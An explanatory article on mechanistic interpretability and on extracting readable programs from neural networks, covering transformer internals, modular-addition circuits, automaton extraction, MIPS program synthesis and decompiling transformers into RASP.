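# Turning what large language models have learned into smaller programs

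## What would it mean to turn a language model into an ordinary program?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its developers choose the shape of the network and write the training procedure. Training then adjusts billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the predictions are good. No programmer writes down how the model should add two numbers or name the owner of a company, yet it does both. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe the weights as implementing "neural algorithms", series of steps that transform an input into an output. They add that in almost all cases developers do not understand these algorithms.

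If those steps exist, someone might find them and write them out as ordinary code. Some people want this so they can check a model, since an engineer can read a page of Python before relying on it but cannot read the ten billion numbers that make up a model. Others mainly want to pay less for each answer. They usually use knowledge distillation, which trains a smaller neural network (the student) to imitate the outputs of a larger one (the teacher) and produces no readable code.

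### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A short example helps explain its parts. Given the words "Beats Music is owned by", a competent model continues with "Apple".

The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose that each of the five words here is one token. Each token has a number, and that number picks out a row in a table of learned vectors (a vector is simply a list of numbers). Five vectors now stand side by side, one for each position in the text, and they pass upward through a stack of layers. A layer never overwrites a vector. It adds to it:

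new vector = old vector + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP layer

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, because whatever an early layer adds stays available to every later layer unless a layer in between cancels it.

Attention heads are the only parts that carry information from one position to another. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update the vector at "by", it multiplies the query of "by" with the key of every position so far, which gives each position a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one. The head then mixes the values in those shares and adds the result to the vector at "by". If "Music" has a share of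 0.9, most of what the head adds comes from "Music".

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, called neurons, sets the negative ones to zero or close to it, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at "by" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

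This much is true of any transformer, but finding out what a particular one does with "Beats Music" takes experiments. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, took about 1,200 such sentences for each of two models, GPT-2 (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion). They blocked the heads at the last position from reading chosen earlier positions, a few layers at a time, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. Blocking access to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers lowered it by up to 60%. Blocking access to the other words lowered it by 35–45%, with the drop coming from earlier layers.

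Geva and colleagues also translated the vector at the last token of the subject into vocabulary words, layer by layer. In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 words appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, and the early MLP layers produced most of this enrichment. Roughly, then, MLP layers add facts about Beats Music at the position of "Music", heads bring the relation "owned by" to the last position, and later heads pull "Apple" out of the enriched vector. They saw this kind of extraction in about 70% of the predictions, after keeping only sentences that the model completed correctly.

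This account has since become standard, with amendments. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026), summarizing earlier work, reports that several mechanisms add their contributions together. Where recall happens also varies between models. In the experiments of *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), recall depended more on early attention layers in models built on Alibaba's Qwen, but on early MLP layers in GPT-2, so a procedure extracted from one model may not describe another.

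### The program that already exists

In a literal sense there is nothing to convert, because a language model already runs as a program, and a short one:

```
tokens = encode(prompt)
while not finished:
    probabilities = transformer(tokens, weights)
    tokens.append(choose(probabilities))
```

The function `transformer` is short too. The tutorial *GPT in 60 Lines of NumPy* (2023) implements all of it in 60 lines of Python, then loads OpenAI's GPT-2 weights into it. Karpathy's *microgpt* takes 200 lines, including the training code, and uses no outside libraries. He writes that everything beyond those 200 lines "is just efficiency". His network has 4,192 weights and learns to make up plausible first names.

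None of this satisfies the people who want a program, because the learned procedure is in the weights, not in the 60 lines that run them. The same lines would run weights that had learned French verse or weights that had learned tax law. The essay *Software 2.0* calls weights a kind of code in a "human unfriendly language", and Elhage and colleagues compare understanding them to turning a compiled binary back into source code. That comparison is a little too generous, because a binary was compiled from source code and the weights were not.

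One obstacle to reading a network's numbers is superposition, in which the network stores more features than a layer has neurons by using overlapping directions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this is a company". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced this effect by training a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, the network kept more than two.

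Five evenly spaced arrows on a flat sheet lie 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers at about 0.31 on each of its two neighbors. Subtracting a small constant and setting negative results to zero removes that false signal, provided that few features are active at once. But each of the two numbers now takes part in several unrelated features, so inspecting neurons one by one no longer works.

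Researchers can nevertheless find steps in a model's computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They approximated its MLP neurons with 30 million features that are easier to interpret, and found a group for "Texas" between "Dallas" and "Austin". When they suppressed that group in the real model and activated the one for "California", the model's answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence of a two-step procedure, though they also found a direct shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also needs the original model's attention patterns for each prompt, so it can explain individual answers but can't replace the model.

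### Three routes

Algorithm extraction starts from a network's weights and tries to recover the procedure in them as code or formulas. It aims to preserve how the network works, including its mistakes. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) automated extraction for small networks that had each learned one simple task on lists of integers, and obtained a correct Python program for 32 of 62 tasks. The last step of its method is symbolic regression, a search for the simplest formula that fits a set of inputs and outputs. Given the pairs 1→3, 2→5 and 3→7, such a search would return 2x + 1. Decompilation, a more ambitious variant, translates the entire network into a program and then shortens it. The program could be written in RASP, a small language whose operations mirror those of a transformer.

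In program distillation, someone asks a language model to write a program for a task, improves the program by testing it, and then runs it without the model. No one examines the model's weights, and the program isn't evidence of how the model itself does the task. For example, a sorting function that a model writes doesn't show how the model sorts a list. Michaud and colleagues tried something similar on the same 62 tasks. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, examples of inputs and outputs and asked for code. It solved 30 tasks, including 19 that extraction also solved and 11 that extraction did not. Extraction solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. Someone who just needs working code could therefore try either method where the other fails.

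Knowledge distillation, the third route, trains the student to approximate the teacher's outputs, typically by penalizing the difference between their probabilities for the next token. It can preserve a wide range of behavior, including behavior that nobody knows how to specify as a task. But the student is also a large set of weights, and it may reach the same answers by different internal steps.

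### Four tests for a replacement

Faithfulness is how closely the replacement reproduces what the original network does, errors included. Size counts the code and any tables or weights it needs. Compute is the amount of computation each answer takes. Readability is harder to define. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals. By that standard, a program is readable if a person can gain this understanding by reading it.

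These can differ even in a trivial case. Suppose a network adds two whole numbers from 0 to 99. It gets all 10,000 pairs right except the 100 in which both numbers end in 9, where it drops the carry and gives 38 for 19 + 29. Here are four possible replacements, with invented figures for the student.

| Replacement | Faithfulness | Size | Readability | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `a + b` | 99% | one line | full | one addition |
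| `a + b`, minus 10 if both end in 9 | 100% | two lines | full | a few operations |
| Table of the network's 10,000 answers | 100% | 10,000 entries | every entry, but no rule | one lookup |
| Student network with half the weights | 99.5% | half the original | none | about half the original |

The first program is the better calculator, so it suits anyone who only wants sums. But it is a poor account of the network because it leaves out the network's fault, which is what an inspector would most need to see. The table leaves nothing out, but it doesn't explain anything, and it holds more than twice as many numbers as Karpathy's entire network.

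A language model outputs probabilities for thousands of tokens, so counting matching answers is too crude. Two other measures are common in this field. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. It is calculated from the loss, which is the average, over all positions, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Karpathy's network begins with a loss of about 3.3, or a perplexity of 27, which is the same as guessing blindly among its 27 tokens. Training lowers the loss to about 2.37, or a perplexity of 10.7, as if the network were choosing among about 11 equally likely tokens.

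The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures faithfulness more directly than perplexity, because it compares the replacement with the original model rather than with a text. Two models can have the same perplexity and still disagree, if each does well on sentences where the other does badly. The divergence is the sum of P × log(P/Q) over all possible tokens, where P is the original's probability for a token and Q is the replacement's. It is zero only when the two models give every token the same probability. If the original gives "Apple" 0.9 and "Sony" 0.1, and the replacement gives them 0.6 and 0.4, "Apple" is the most likely token in both, but the divergence is 0.23.

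### Why running a model costs what it does

An ordinary transformer uses each of its weights about once for every token it reads or writes, in one multiplication and one addition. Llama 2-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion weights, therefore performs about 26 billion operations to produce one token of an answer, even when the question is as simple as 19 + 29.

Yet arithmetic often takes less time than fetching data from memory. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chips must fetch its weights again for each token. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, works through the example of Llama 2-13B running on eight of Google's TPU v5e chips. The weights take up 26 gigabytes. A text of 8,192 tokens adds 6.7 gigabytes of stored keys and values, the KV cache, which saves the model from reprocessing the earlier text at every step.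 Moving all this takes about 5 milliseconds per token, while the arithmetic would take about 0.02 milliseconds at the chips' full speed. Nvidia's H100 chip has the same constraint. According to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, it needs 24 milliseconds to read its 80 gigabytes of memory, which limits a model of that size to about 42 tokens a second. Memory, rather than arithmetic, is the defining constraint across chip designs generally, according to the review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

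Providers answer many users at once, since one reading of the weights can serve them all. On the TPU v5e, a batch must reach about 240 requests before arithmetic on the weights becomes the limit on speed. The KV cache reduces the saving because each request needs its own, and the caches for four long texts take up more memory than the weights of Llama 2-13B. Very large models run across many chips, so *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) also accounts for the bandwidth and delays of the network between them.

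A student with a tenth of the weights needs about a tenth of the arithmetic and a tenth of the weight data read from memory, but its KV cache shrinks only to the extent that it has fewer layers and heads. Replacing a single part with code saves much less. The 40 MLP layers of Llama 2-13B hold 8.5 billion of its weights, so a program that fully replaced one of them, and needed no resources itself, would remove about 1.6% of the weights the chips read for each token.

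## How is an algorithm read out of a small network?

Researchers extracted programs from neural networks long before large language models existed. They worked on recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a state, a fixed-length list of numbers, after each symbol. After the last symbol, the network converts the state into an answer, such as "valid" or "invalid".

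A finite-state machine, or finite automaton, works in much the same way but is far simpler. It has a limited number of states and a table giving the next state for each combination of state and symbol. A machine that rejects any string of 0s and 1s containing three 0s in a row needs only four states:

```
zeros = 0                  # the state: 0, 1, 2 or 3
for symbol in text:
    if zeros < 3:
        zeros = zeros + 1 if symbol == "0" else 0
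accept = zeros < 3
```

A recurrent network that has learned the same rule might have a state of 100 decimal numbers, which can take practically unlimited values. To extract the machine, someone has to find out which of those values represent the same state of the machine.

Omlin and Giles published an early method in 1996 for networks whose state consisted of 8 numbers. They divided the range of each number into equal intervals, treated each combination of intervals as one state of the extracted machine, and followed the network from one combination to the next. With 50 numbers, just cutting each range in half gives 2^50 combinations, more than a quadrillion. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, tried this method on larger networks. It didn't finish within their limit of 1,000 seconds, and the incomplete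 machines often had over 60,000 states.

Weiss and colleagues started from the network's behavior instead. They used L*, an algorithm from 1987 that builds the smallest machine consistent with a set of answers about which strings are valid. To get the answers, the software runs the network on each string. L* gives two strings separate states only if adding the same ending to both can leave one valid and the other invalid. In the example above, "0" and "00" need separate states. Both are valid, but adding another 0 to each gives "00", which is valid, and "000", which isn't.

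L* also requires a test of whether its finished machine matches the network on every string, which nobody can carry out. Weiss and colleagues approximated this test with a second, rougher machine, made by dividing the network's possible states into regions. Whenever the two machines gave different answers for a string, the researchers ran the network on it. They gave the string to L* as a counterexample if the L* machine was wrong, or split one of the rough machine's regions if that machine was wrong. The process stopped when the two machines agreed, though this doesn't guarantee that either matches the network.

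The method recovered the correct machine for seven standard test languages, including the rule against 000, in under two seconds each. It recovered exactly the intended language from 36 of 54 networks trained on randomly generated languages.

The method also found faults that ordinary testing had missed. One network had learned to recognize simple email addresses and made no errors on 40,000 training examples or 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, the method found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. But the method never produced a usable machine for this network. Its best attempt had 134 states and matched the network's answers on the training examples little better than chance. Weiss and colleagues suspected that no small machine could represent what the network had learned.

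A transformer's stored keys and values grow with the text, so it has no fixed-length state to divide up. The best-known extraction from a transformer therefore began with its weights and internal vectors.

### Adding by rotation

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping around at 113. The network had four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. Each number was a separate token, so nothing in the input indicated that 4 comes after 3.

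They found that the network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. This is easier to follow with a modulus of 5, where neighboring numbers are 72 degrees apart. To add 3 and 4:

1. The embedding table (the table of learned vectors) converts each number into the cosine and sine of its angle. The angle for 3 is 216 degrees, which gives (−0.81, −0.59). For 4 it is 288 degrees, which gives (0.31, −0.95).
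2. The attention and MLP layers combine these with two school identities, cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. The results are −0.81 and 0.59, which are the cosine and sine of 144 degrees. That is the angle for 2, the correct answer.
3. The output matrices give each candidate answer c a score, the cosine of the angle between c and this result. The score is highest, at 1, when c is 2.

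One circle gives a weak signal when there are many numbers. With 113 of them, the runners-up score 0.998 against 1 for the right answer. The network therefore uses several circles at once, each with the numbers in a different order. In the example with 5, a second circle could have steps of 144 degrees instead of 72. Adding the scores from both circles separates the right answer clearly from the rest:

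| Candidate answer | Score, 72-degree steps | Score, 144-degree steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

The network of Nanda and colleagues used five circles, whose steps are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times 360/113 degrees. These multipliers are called frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a similar combination in two-layer networks as majority voting among frequencies. Written as code, and leaving out a fitted weight for each frequency, the extracted procedure is:

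```
def add_mod_113(a, b):
    def score(c):
        return sum(cos(2 * pi * k * (a + b - c) / 113)
                   for k in (14, 35, 41, 42, 52))
    return max(range(113), key=score)
```

A programmer would write `(a + b) % 113`. Even the longer version simplifies the network's computation, because the network never calculates `a + b`. It computes the cosine of the combined angle from products of sines and cosines.

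Several kinds of evidence support this account. The embedding table consists almost entirely of waves at six frequencies, five of which matter later in the network. The formula, with its fitted weights, explains 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network, its accuracy fell to chance, and when they removed all the others, it did slightly better. Substituting the formula's scores for the network's own lowered the loss on test pairs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the formula adds slightly better than the network and isn't perfectly faithful to it.

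Knowing the procedure helped explain a delay in the network's learning, called grokking. The network soon got all its training pairs right but failed on new ones until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its test accuracy rose sharply. Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network relied on the five frequencies at each stage, and found that the rotation method had been developing gradually before the rise. The rise came as training removed the memorized answers.

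### Do all networks add this way?

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. The first, a standard transformer, added angles as described above, a method they call the Clock. In the second, they fixed the attention shares in advance, so the heads could not multiply a feature of one number by a feature of the other. This network also arranged the numbers in circles, but it seemed to use a different method, which they call the Pizza, that takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on each circle.

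A clock face shows why the midpoint of two numbers is enough to find their sum. Several pairs add up to 4 when sums wrap around at 12. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies on the line from the center to 2, and so does the midpoint of 12 and 4. The midpoint of 6 and 10 lies on the same line, extended through the center toward 8. Each sum has its own line, so the network only needs to find the line closest to the midpoint. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza. Finding the right slice requires absolute values, which MLP neurons can compute easily, but no multiplication.

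The weakness is that pairs on opposite sides of the clock all have the same midpoint. 1 and 7 add up to 8, while 2 and 8 add up to 10, but both midpoints are at the exact center. The formulas for the score of a candidate c differ in the same way, where w is the size of one step around the circle:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is zero for two numbers opposite each other on a circle. Zhong and colleagues restricted the second network to one circle at a time and found that the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, against 75% for the Clock formula. The network got 32.8% of pairs right with one circle and 91.4% with three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another.

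Researchers disagree about whether these are two different methods. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues analyzed the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, along with hundreds of new ones. In both designs, the values entering the MLP neurons formed the same filled disc, the shape that the Pizza method predicts. They conclude that both designs use one algorithm and that the Clock, though possible in theory, doesn't arise naturally. Some of the same researchers had already argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that a single, more abstract procedure covers all these networks.

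Yet the difference in the scores remains. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the right answer's score depends on the distance between the two numbers, on a scale where low values indicate the Pizza. Their two networks had values of 0.85 and 0.17. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) applied the same measure to networks trained on addition modulo 31 with several different learning rules, and all had values between 0.976 and 0.990, well into the Clock range.

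Both sides accept the circles and the frequencies. They disagree about what happens between the embedding table and the final scores, even though the networks have a single layer and the task is one of the most closely studied in the field. A formula can therefore predict a network's answers almost perfectly while the network's intermediate steps remain uncertain.

### An automatic method

Nanda and colleagues did their analysis by hand. Michaud and colleagues developed an automated method, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis). Like the older work on finite-state machines, it uses recurrent networks, but it looks for numbers in the networks' states and formulas that connect them rather than producing a table of states.

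MIPS first searches for the smallest network that can do the task, because a small network has less room for complications. Five settings determine the size, including how many numbers the state holds, and they allow about 75 million combinations. The search tries increasingly large networks, training each size from five random starting points, until one gets every test answer right. It then works back toward the smallest size that still succeeds. Sixteen of the 62 tasks needed only one number in the state, and the most any task needed was 81. A network that repeats the item from k steps earlier needed k + 1 numbers, just enough to store the current item and the k before it.

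Even a minimal network has weights that look random, because many different sets of weights give the same behavior. For example, doubling every number in the state and halving the weights that read it leaves the answers unchanged. The next step, normalization, chooses the simplest of these equivalent versions. It rescales the state, then changes the state's coordinates so that each number depends on as few of the others as possible. It then removes unnecessary constants and finally rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number to that number.

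Normalization makes the code extracted from a network that adds up the last five items of a list much easier to read. In the code that Michaud and colleagues extracted without normalization, five variables start at values such as 198 and 483, and a typical line is `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`. With normalization, all five start at zero and the same line becomes `next_b = a`. The variables now hold the last five items, and the program adds them up.

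MIPS then collects the states that the network passes through and looks for clusters. If the clusters form a regular grid, they probably represent whole numbers. Suppose the state is a single number and takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are 1.5, 3.0 and 1.5, all multiples of 1.5, so the values are:

1.5 × 1 + 0.2, 1.5 × 2 + 0.2, 1.5 × 4 + 0.2 and 1.5 × 5 + 0.2

The network is therefore storing 1, 2, 4 and 5 in encoded form, and 3 never appeared in the data. It could also be storing 0, 1, 3 and 4 with an offset of 1.7. Either choice works as long as the rest of the program uses it too. When the state contains several numbers, the grid is usually slanted and stretched, and MIPS finds its basic cell by comparing volumes instead of gaps. Real states are also noisy, so MIPS accepts small remainders. It tries various tolerances and keeps the grid that gives the shortest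 description of the data.

Other tasks produce clusters that represent bits. In the network that adds two binary numbers, about 10,000 recorded states fell into four tight clusters, enough for two bits. It isn't known in advance which cluster represents which pair of bits, so MIPS tries all 24 assignments and keeps the one that leads to the shortest program. Three bits would have 40,320 assignments and four bits about 21 trillion, so trying them all soon becomes impractical.

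Now MIPS can write the network as a table that gives the next state and the output for every state and input. The last step is to find formulas that reproduce the table. For bits, it writes out a logical formula that is certain to be correct, then looks for a shorter one. For whole numbers, it first tries a linear formula with rounded coefficients. If that fails, it tests every formula of up to six symbols, built from operations such as addition, remainder and absolute value.

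For binary addition, the result is the method that children learn for column addition. With clearer variable names, the program is:

```
carry = 0
for x, y in zip(first, second):     # lowest digit first
    digit = x ^ y ^ carry           # 1 if an odd number of them are 1
    carry = x + y + carry > 1       # 1 if at least two of them are 1
    output.append(digit)
```

To add 3 and 1, the network reads their binary digits backward, as 1, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0. In the first column, 1 and 1 give 0 with a carry of 1. In the second, 1, 0 and the carry again give 0 with a carry of 1. In the third, only the carry is left, so the digit is 1. The output 0, 0, 1 is binary 100, or 4, written backward. One of the two bits in the network's state is the output digit and the other is the carry, though no one programmed the network to carry.

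Because the result is ordinary code, Michaud and colleagues could prove, rather than just test, that it adds any two binary numbers correctly. They wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, but they did so by hand and only for this program.

### Where it worked

Most of the 32 tasks that MIPS solved needed only linear or logical formulas:

| Kind of formula | Examples | Solved |
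|---|---|---|
| Linear | sum of the last five numbers | 17 of 18 |
| Logical, on bits | binary addition | 10 of 15 |
| Other formulas on whole numbers | maximum so far, remainders | 5 of 27 |
| Outside the method's scope | palindromes, dithering | 0 of 2 |

Small changes to a task could determine whether MIPS succeeded. It extracted binary addition but not addition in bases 3 to 7, and a running total modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8. Michaud and colleagues describe two main causes of failure. In some networks, noise put a few wrong numbers in the table, so no simple formula fitted it exactly, even when a person could see the intended rule. Other networks, such as those that track the most frequent number so far, stored information in continuous values that did not form clusters.

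Rotation may explain some of MIPS's failures on remainders. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found that a recurrent network trained on modular addition also uses waves at a few frequencies. Five or seven points spaced evenly around a circle don't fit on any regular grid, so MIPS would not recognize them as whole numbers. Rotation can't explain all the failures, because four or six such points do fit on a regular grid.

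The score of 32 out of 62 also excludes some harder cases. Michaud and colleagues were testing extraction rather than learning, so they dropped every task on which no network reached 100% accuracy. The score therefore measures how often MIPS could read the algorithm out of a small network that had learned its task perfectly, not how often MIPS would work on a new task.

The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo is now mainly of historical interest. The 13 tasks that only MIPS solved include binary addition and the difference between the last two numbers. But the test was uneven, because GPT-4 Turbo was given input and output lists of ten elements and three attempts per task, while the networks trained on batches of 4,096 examples for at least 10,000 steps. Chance probably mattered too, since GPT-4 Turbo solved the sums of the last four, five, six and seven numbers but failed on the sums of the last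 two and three.

In more recent tests on related tasks, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026), in *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 one attempt at each of a set of formal programming problems. Specialized search tools either beat it or did about as well, depending on the type of problem, and were always faster.

In *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026), Chan and Cotterell used *CodeARC* (2025), a benchmark in which a model must work out 1,114 hidden Python functions from examples. Like Weiss and colleagues, they chose new inputs deliberately. A language model wrote candidate programs, and their software then tested the hidden function on the input that would best separate the candidates. With ten starting examples, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B from 30% to 42%, the best result among six small open models.

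These results don't show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. Most of the 62 tasks have solutions only a few lines long, so a current model would probably solve most of them from a reasonable number of examples. MIPS would then be less useful for getting working code, but no less useful for finding out what a particular network does.

MIPS is also limited for that purpose because it trains the network it explains. It can look for the smallest network that works, whereas someone inspecting a language model has to take the network as it is, with billions of weights and thousands of abilities mixed together. Michaud and colleagues left larger networks and transformers to future work. The Discrete Transformer, a later design, applies formula fitting to transformers, but only to ones built to allow it.

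## Can a trained transformer be decompiled into a short program?

Decompiling an ordinary transformer takes a programming language whose operations match what a transformer can do. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, who had earlier extracted finite-state machines from recurrent networks, designed such a language, RASP, in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). A RASP program handles all positions of a text at once and has three main operations:

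- `select` compares all pairs of positions and marks those that meet a condition.
- `aggregate` gives each position the average of the values at the positions it selected.
- Elementwise operations change the value at each position separately. For example, `3 * indices` turns the positions of the letters in "hello" into 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12.

Two lines are enough to reverse a text:

```
flip = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
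reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

In "cat", the positions are 0, 1 and 2, and `length - indices - 1` gives 2, 1 and 0. Position 0 selects position 2, position 1 selects itself and position 2 selects position 0, so `aggregate` returns "tac". If a position selects two others that hold 10 and 20, `aggregate` gives it their average, 15.

An attention head does roughly what `select` and `aggregate` do together, and an MLP layer does roughly what an elementwise operation does. But in the reversal program, the first position reads from the last, which a language model can't do. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a version of RASP called RASP-L, in which each position reads only from itself and earlier positions.

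*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. It converts elementwise operations into MLP layers and each pair of `select` and `aggregate` into an attention head. Researchers know which program each compiled network contains, so they use these networks to test interpretability methods.

Several groups have tried to recover the RASP program from the weights Tracr produces. This is easier than decompiling a trained network, because the weights are unusually tidy and a program certainly exists. For more realistic tests, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) converts compiled networks into ones whose weights are distributed like those of trained networks.

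A network trained in the usual way poses two further problems. The first is that nobody knows in advance whether it contains a short program. The second is that earlier translations of transformers into logic produced a formula for each number in the residual stream, and a single one of those numbers usually means nothing by itself. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) found a way around the second problem and used it to investigate the first.

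### An exact translation

Their version of the language, D-RASP, starts with two variables. `token` records the token at each position, and `pos` records the position itself. The networks they studied are built like GPT-2, which adds a learned vector for the token to a learned vector for the position. An attention score multiplies the sum at one position by the sum at another, so the score expands like (a + b)(c + d) into four products: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position.

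Each product becomes a `select` line with its own table of numbers. The token-by-token table has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. In a network that reads numbers, the entry in row 7 and column 4 is the score that a position holding 7 gives to a position holding 4. A person can look up this score without knowing anything about the network's internal vectors. The table is the same size whether those vectors have 16 numbers or 256.

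The expansion above requires contributions that don't affect each other, but layer normalization in GPT-2 makes them do so. Before each attention and MLP layer, it subtracts the average of a vector's numbers and divides by their spread. If one contribution to the vector grows, so does the spread, and the other contributions shrink.

Huang and colleagues replaced the changing divisor in each normalization step with a fixed one and checked whether the network still gave the same answers. They proved that if the answers stay the same, some D-RASP program computes exactly what the network does. They cite Baroni and colleagues, who fine-tuned trained language models to run with fixed divisors, with little loss of performance.

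The exact program is far too long to read, because each layer can build on every variable from the layers before it. With four heads, each variable leads to four new ones, one per head. The MLP layer then doubles the total, so the number of variables grows tenfold per layer. `select` compares variables in pairs, so the number of lines grows even faster:

| Layer | Variables after it | Lines it adds |
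|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 34 |
| 2 | 200 | 1,780 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 161,800 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 16,018,000 |

Another 20,002 lines turn the variables into a prediction, bringing the total to 16,201,616. By the same formula, the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers of 12 heads, would need about 6 × 10³² lines.

### Making it shorter

Huang and colleagues simplify the model in stages, without ever writing out the full program. They first remove unnecessary connections between whole heads and MLP layers. They then split the remaining connections into separate paths, and finally into the individual products in the attention scores, removing more each time.

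To test a connection, the software replaces whatever passes through it with the same constant for every input. If the network's answers don't change, it didn't need that connection. The software tests all the connections together by training a gate for each one, trying to close as many gates as possible while keeping the KL divergence from the original network small. It also trains the constants, which accounts for some of the agreement with the original network.

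The shortened program still contains tables of learned numbers. The software tries to replace each table with a primitive, which is a named pattern from a small library. The primitive `k == q` gives a high score only when two values are equal, and `k == q - 1` does so only for the position just before. The library also has functions that can replace MLP layers, such as one that keeps only the largest entry in a list.

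This worked for 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the operations that produce output scores and 19% of the MLP operations. A person has to interpret the rest from charts. For example, the extracted program for sorting numbers has five lines, but the first refers to a table of more than 22,000 entries. The chart of this table shows the highest scores for numbers slightly larger than the current one, which is how the network finds the next number in order. The program's MLP operation also remains a learned function, and sample inputs show that it picks out the largest entry.

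Huang and colleagues measure faithfulness by match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program and the network output the same token at every position of the answer. One different token in a 70-token answer makes the whole input a mismatch, but differences in probability don't count if the most probable token stays the same. They consider a decompilation successful if match accuracy reaches 90%, a threshold they chose by common sense, and keep the shortest program that reaches it. Match accuracy averaged 95% across successful cases after the last step. Two programs fell to 80% and 86%, below the threshold, when primitives replaced their tables.

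### Copying a list

One of the networks had two layers with one head each, and had learned to copy a list of numbers without repeats. It reads a start marker, the list and a separator, then writes the list again, followed by an end marker. The software replaced every table in this program with a primitive. Without its special handling of the markers, the program is:

```
1  s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k == q - 1))
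2  a1 = aggregate(s1, token)
3  s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k == q))
4  a2 = aggregate(s2, token)
5  copy_score = project(a2, op=(inp == out))
6  end_score = project(op=(out == end))
7  prediction = softmax(copy_score + end_score)
```

Suppose the list is 7, 4, 9. Line 1 selects the position just before each position, and line 2 copies the token from there into `a1`:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
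|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `token` | start | 7 | 4 | 9 | separator |
| `a1` (previous token) | – | start | 7 | 4 | 9 |

Line 3 searches for a position where `a1` equals the current token, and line 4 copies the token at that position into `a2`. Line 5 gives that token a high score, and line 6 always gives the end marker a small one. Line 7 turns the scores into probabilities.

The first prediction comes at the separator, where a special rule searches `a1` for the start marker. It finds position 1, which holds 7, so the network writes 7. The current token is now 7, and `a1` is 7 at position 2, which holds 4, so the network writes 4. In the same way, 4 leads to position 3, and the network writes 9. Then 9 leads to position 4, which holds the separator. The separator gives no number a high score, so the small score from line 6 is enough to produce the end marker.

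The method works only if no number in the list repeats. If the list were 7, 4, 7, 9, `a1` would be 7 at two positions, and line 4 would return a mixture of 4 and 9.
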